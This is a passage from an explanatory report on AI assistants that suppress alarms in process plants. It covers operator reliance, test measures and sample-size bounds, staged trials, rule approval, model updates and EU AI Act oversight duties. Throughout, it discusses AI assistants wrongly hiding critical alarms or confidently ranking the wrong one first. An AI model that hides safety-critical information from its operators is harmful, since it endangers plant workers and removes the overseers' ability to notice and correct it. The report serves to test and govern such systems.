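An employer could reply that awareness matters only because it helps prevent accidents. If the operator and the assistant together prevent more of them, it may not matter that the operator understands less. The drone experiment gives this some support, because participants caught more problems with the planner without a measurably more accurate picture afterwards.

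The reply is reasonable as long as the comparison includes the times when the assistant fails. Suppose operators without an assistant handle 80% of upsets successfully. With it, they handle 95% when it works and 40% when it doesn't. If it fails in a share f of upsets, the combination does better overall when

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.40 × f > 0.80

This holds as long as the assistant fails in fewer than about 27% of upsets, which many assistants could probably achieve.

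But some upsets are more serious than others, and the unusual faults on which an assistant is most likely to fail may do more damage. Suppose the kind of upset that defeats the assistant does ten times as much harm as others when handled badly, and operators working alone would still handle 80% of that kind. The assistant then reduces total harm only if it fails in fewer than about 3.6% of upsets. If lack of practice later lowers the operators' success when the assistant fails from 40% to 20%, the limit falls to about 2.4%, so an assistant that reduced harm in its first year could increase it by its fifth without any change to its software.

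The reply also fails when the operator has duties that depend on understanding the plant, such as briefing the next shift, telling a field worker which pipe is safe to open and deciding when to evacuate. An operator who has followed every recommendation correctly may still be unable to do these things.

An operator may also be unable to tell that the assistant has failed. An operator who sees a blank screen knows to take over, but gets no such warning when the assistant confidently ranks the wrong alarm first. One who has stopped following the plant is unlikely to notice the mistake. The formaldehyde experiments don't show how often this would happen, because they measured the joint result only on three faults that the assistant had been built to handle.

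## How should an assistant be tested before it may suppress alerts?

Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive during an upset, and the operator needs ten of them to prevent serious harm. An assistant that hides 900 alarms cuts the total by 90%, whether it hides none of those ten or all of them.

The usual measures of an alarm system do not distinguish between these cases. The measures recommended by the IChemE Safety Centre are counts, rates and shares, such as the number of shelved alarms or the share of time spent in an alarm flood. An assistant that hid every alarm would meet the targets for peak rate and time in flood.

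### Measures that reflect safety

**Critical alerts wrongly hidden.** Suppose the assistant hides 900 alarms, including three of the ten critical ones. Its supplier can truthfully report that only 0.3% of the hidden alarms were critical, but the assistant has also hidden 30% of the critical alarms, so testers should report both figures. A critical alarm that the assistant defers until it is too late to act also counts as wrongly hidden. Engineers should decide which alarms were critical before they see what the assistant did with them, or they may be tempted to excuse its choices.

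Tests should measure how long the operator takes to notice a second fault, starting from when the fault first shows in the readings. Starting when its alert reaches the screen would leave out any delay the assistant caused. The average time can mislead because it excludes crews that never notice. Suppose ten crews without the assistant all notice the fault, after three minutes on average. With the assistant, eight crews notice after two minutes and two never do, yet the average has improved. The share of crews that notice in time to act is a better measure.

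**Delay to the first useful alert** is the time from the start of a fault to the first alert that lets the operator choose the right action. Testers should report the longest delays as well as the average. If the delay is five seconds in 95 floods and five minutes in another five, the average is only about 20 seconds, even though an alert with a four-minute deadline would have arrived too late in those five floods.

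Testers should measure how operators perform when the assistant fails during an alarm flood. They should stop the assistant partway through some floods, and in others leave it running with the wrong alarm ranked first. They can then record how many alarms go missing, how long the operator takes to work out the state of the plant, and whether the operator brings the upset under control. They should compare these results with those of crews who worked without the assistant from the start, because taking over halfway may be harder than never having had help.

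### How many cases are enough?

If an assistant wrongly hides a share p of the alarms it suppresses, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n reviewed cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an assistant that hides 10,000 alarms a year would wrongly hide 100 of them. If the plant will accept only one wrongly hidden alarm a year, the error rate must be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 reviewed cases without an error. If reviewers find any errors, they need to check more cases.

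| Wrongly hidden alarms found in the review | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |

At one minute per case, one person would need 500 hours to review 30,000 alarms. The assistant would take three years to hide that many, and both the plant and the software may change in that time.

Critical alarms are even rarer. To show that the assistant hides fewer than 1% of them, a test must include about 300 critical alarms, and the assistant must hide none of them. A plant that has 30 critical alarms a year would need ten years of records.

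### Why a flood counts as one case

The 3/n rule assumes that each case is an independent test. Alarms from one flood don't meet that assumption, because they often share a cause. If the assistant hides 40 alarms because it decides that a stopped pump explains them all, those alarms test only one diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by

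1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of alarms in each flood and r is the correlation between errors in the same flood, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Suppose the 30,000 reviewed alarms came from 100 floods of 300 alarms each. With r at 0.1, they are worth only about 970 independent cases. The upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%, or 31 wrongly hidden alarms a year instead of one.

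A review that finds no errors can't be used to estimate r, so the cautious choice is to count floods. A hundred floods without an error show only that the assistant makes errors in fewer than about 3% of floods.

Parvez's refinery records, described earlier, contained 103 floods from six months. An assistant that made no serious error in any of them could still make one in up to 2.9% of floods, or six a year. This bound assumes the floods were independent, but at least 12 had similar causes and happened within a few days of each other. Counting those 12 as one leaves 92 cases and raises the bound to 3.3%.

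Therefore, if an assistant can hide any alarm it chooses, no practical test can show that it wrongly hides only one in 10,000. Engineers can test narrow rules more thoroughly because they can check the logic as well as count results. For a rule that hides low-flow alarms while both pumps are off, they can list the possible pump states and signal faults and check the rule against each one. They can't list every case for a language model's judgement, which is a good reason to let it hide only alarms whose loss would do little harm.

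### Four stages of testing

Testing can start where mistakes cost nothing and move towards real suppression. Each stage answers questions that the earlier ones leave open.

The IChemE Safety Centre suggests judging a proposed change by asking how the past month or year of alarms would have looked with it in place. Engineers can test an assistant this way by replaying recorded alarm floods at their original speed, giving it only the information available at each moment. The floods should be more recent than any the assistant learned from. If the software can give different answers to the same input, engineers should also run each flood several times.

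Replaying recorded alarms can show which critical alarms the assistant hides and whether it keeps up with the rate of alarms, but not how an operator would have behaved with a shorter list. The records contain only faults that have already happened, and they omit any alarms that the old system removed before logging.

**Silent running.** The assistant then receives live alarms and logs what it would have hidden, while operators continue to use the present system. This can reveal problems that tidy records don't show, such as lost messages, unsynchronised clocks and slow responses under real load. But alarm floods may be too rare to show that the assistant is reliable. A plant with two floods a week would have about 26 in three months, and even if the assistant handled them all correctly, its true failure rate could still be 11% of floods.

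Silent running can also make the assistant look safer than it is. Suppose an operator responds to a low-level alarm that the assistant would have hidden, and the level recovers. The alarm looks harmless in the log because the operator acted on it. Reviewers should therefore examine every alarm that the assistant would have hidden and the operator acted on.

**Simulator trials** are the only stage at which testers can safely find out what happens when operators depend on the assistant. Professional crews should work through alert floods with and without the assistant, in varied order, while testers add problems it was not designed for. In the furnace example, the fuel valve could stick open two minutes after the feed pump stops. In other runs, a valve could show as open when it is closed, as at Milford Haven, or the assistant could stop without warning.

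These trials can measure how quickly crews notice the second fault and how well they recover when the assistant fails, but not how often such faults occur in the real plant or how much skill operators will lose over several years. They are also small, so even if 12 crews all notice the second fault in time, the true share of crews that would miss it could be as high as 22%.

**Limited suppression.** The plant can then let the assistant hide a few types of alarm, starting with those that have minor consequences and are backed up by other protection. Engineers should review every hidden alarm at first. Later they can review a random sample, plus every alarm hidden during an alarm flood. They can't rely on operators to report mistakes, because operators may never learn that an alarm was missing.

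This stage shows how operators behave when mistakes have real consequences, including whether they check the hidden list or switch the assistant off. It provides little evidence about rare disasters or other types of alarm. The plant should decide beforehand what would end the trial. A sensible rule is to stop suppressing a type of alarm if even one critical alarm of that type is wrongly hidden, and to resume only when engineers have found the reason.

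### Who approves a new rule?

Once suppression is in use, someone will want to extend it. IEC's alarm standard has clauses on managing changes, auditing and detecting unauthorised suppression. It requires testing for new or modified alarm systems and for "highly managed" alarms (those a site places under stricter control), but only recommends it for other new or modified alarms. According to the text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the standard sets some requirements for approving changes but leaves the procedure to each site.

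The IChemE Safety Centre wants an approval process for every agreed change, and a formal hazard study as well for large redesigns. It also wants sites to document any change in how much their safety studies rely on alarms. For example, a safety study's risk estimate may depend on an operator responding to a high-level alarm before a tank overflows. If the assistant can hide that alarm, the estimate is no longer valid.

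Under a reasonable procedure, a suppression rule would need approval from an engineer who knows the hazard, an operator who works at that console and whoever maintains the safety study. The assistant or its supplier could propose a rule but should not approve it, since engineers rejected most of AlertGuardian's proposals.

There is no time for such a review during an upset, so the operator can shelve a troublesome alarm and let the approval team decide the next day whether a permanent rule is justified.

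### Models that change

This process suits fixed rules, which engineers can read, test and sign off one at a time. But a new version of a language model can change decisions about thousands of alarms at once, and nobody can identify those changes by reading its code.

The plant can still compare the two versions by replaying recorded alarms through both. If they agree on 99% of 20,000 alarms, engineers have 200 to review, starting with any that the old version showed and the new one hides. If the new version passes, it should still run silently for a while, because the versions may differ on faults that are not in the records. The old version's earlier count of error-free cases does not carry over in full to the new one.

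AlertGuardian's results suggest that replacing a manual can change what an assistant does, so changes to instructions, reference documents and confidence limits should go through the same approval process as changes to the model. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract should prevent the supplier from replacing it without notice.

A model that keeps learning from operators is harder to control, because it has no fixed version to approve. The EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, partly addresses this problem. It requires a new assessment of such a system after a substantial modification, but changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment (*Article 43.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools). A change of software architecture, for example, may require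 a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

A supplier could therefore declare that the assistant may adjust its delay for minor alarms within a range of 10 to 60 seconds, and test both ends of that range. A promise that the assistant will "improve with use" would probably be too vague, since nobody can assess a change the supplier has not described.

### Does the AI Act cover an alert assistant?

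Most of the high-risk duties apply only if the assistant is a high-risk system, which often depends on whether it is a "safety component". A 2026 amendment narrowed that term. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience does not qualify, which probably exempts an assistant that sorts maintenance reminders. Software does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety, and this probably covers an assistant that can hide a gas alarm.

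Whether an assistant counts as high-risk also depends on its sector. The European Commission lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. Its draft examples include AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* cites another example from the same draft, an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system. Oil refineries are not on the list, so an assistant in one would be high-risk only by another route, such as being part of a regulated product, which is how medical devices can qualify.

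The duties apply to a supplier even when an operator makes the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

A plant can also take on a supplier's duties by accident. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that whoever modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its legal provider. This could happen to a water company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its alarms and lets it suppress them. The original supplier would normally have to help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

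### What human oversight requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

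Suppression makes some of these duties harder to meet. An operator cannot override a decision to hide an alarm without knowing about it, so Article 14 would probably require at least a visible count of hidden alarms and a quick way to recall them. Stopping the assistant may also bring the hidden alarms back all at once. The test in which the assistant fails during an alarm flood would show whether the operator can cope.

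Article 14 sets no limit on wrongly hidden alarms, and a plant could satisfy its wording with a warning label and a stop button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias is difficult to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Context matters in an alarm flood, where an operator with 4.8 seconds per alarm may understand automation bias and still have no time to check the assistant's work.

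These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, also postponed them.

| Kind of system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as electricity and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Matching rules under machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
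| Aircraft | No fixed date; regulators must take the requirements into account in new aviation rules |

The first two dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

The Act applies to an assistant already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private electricity company that installs an assistant in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption also gives the company a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would make the assistant safer.
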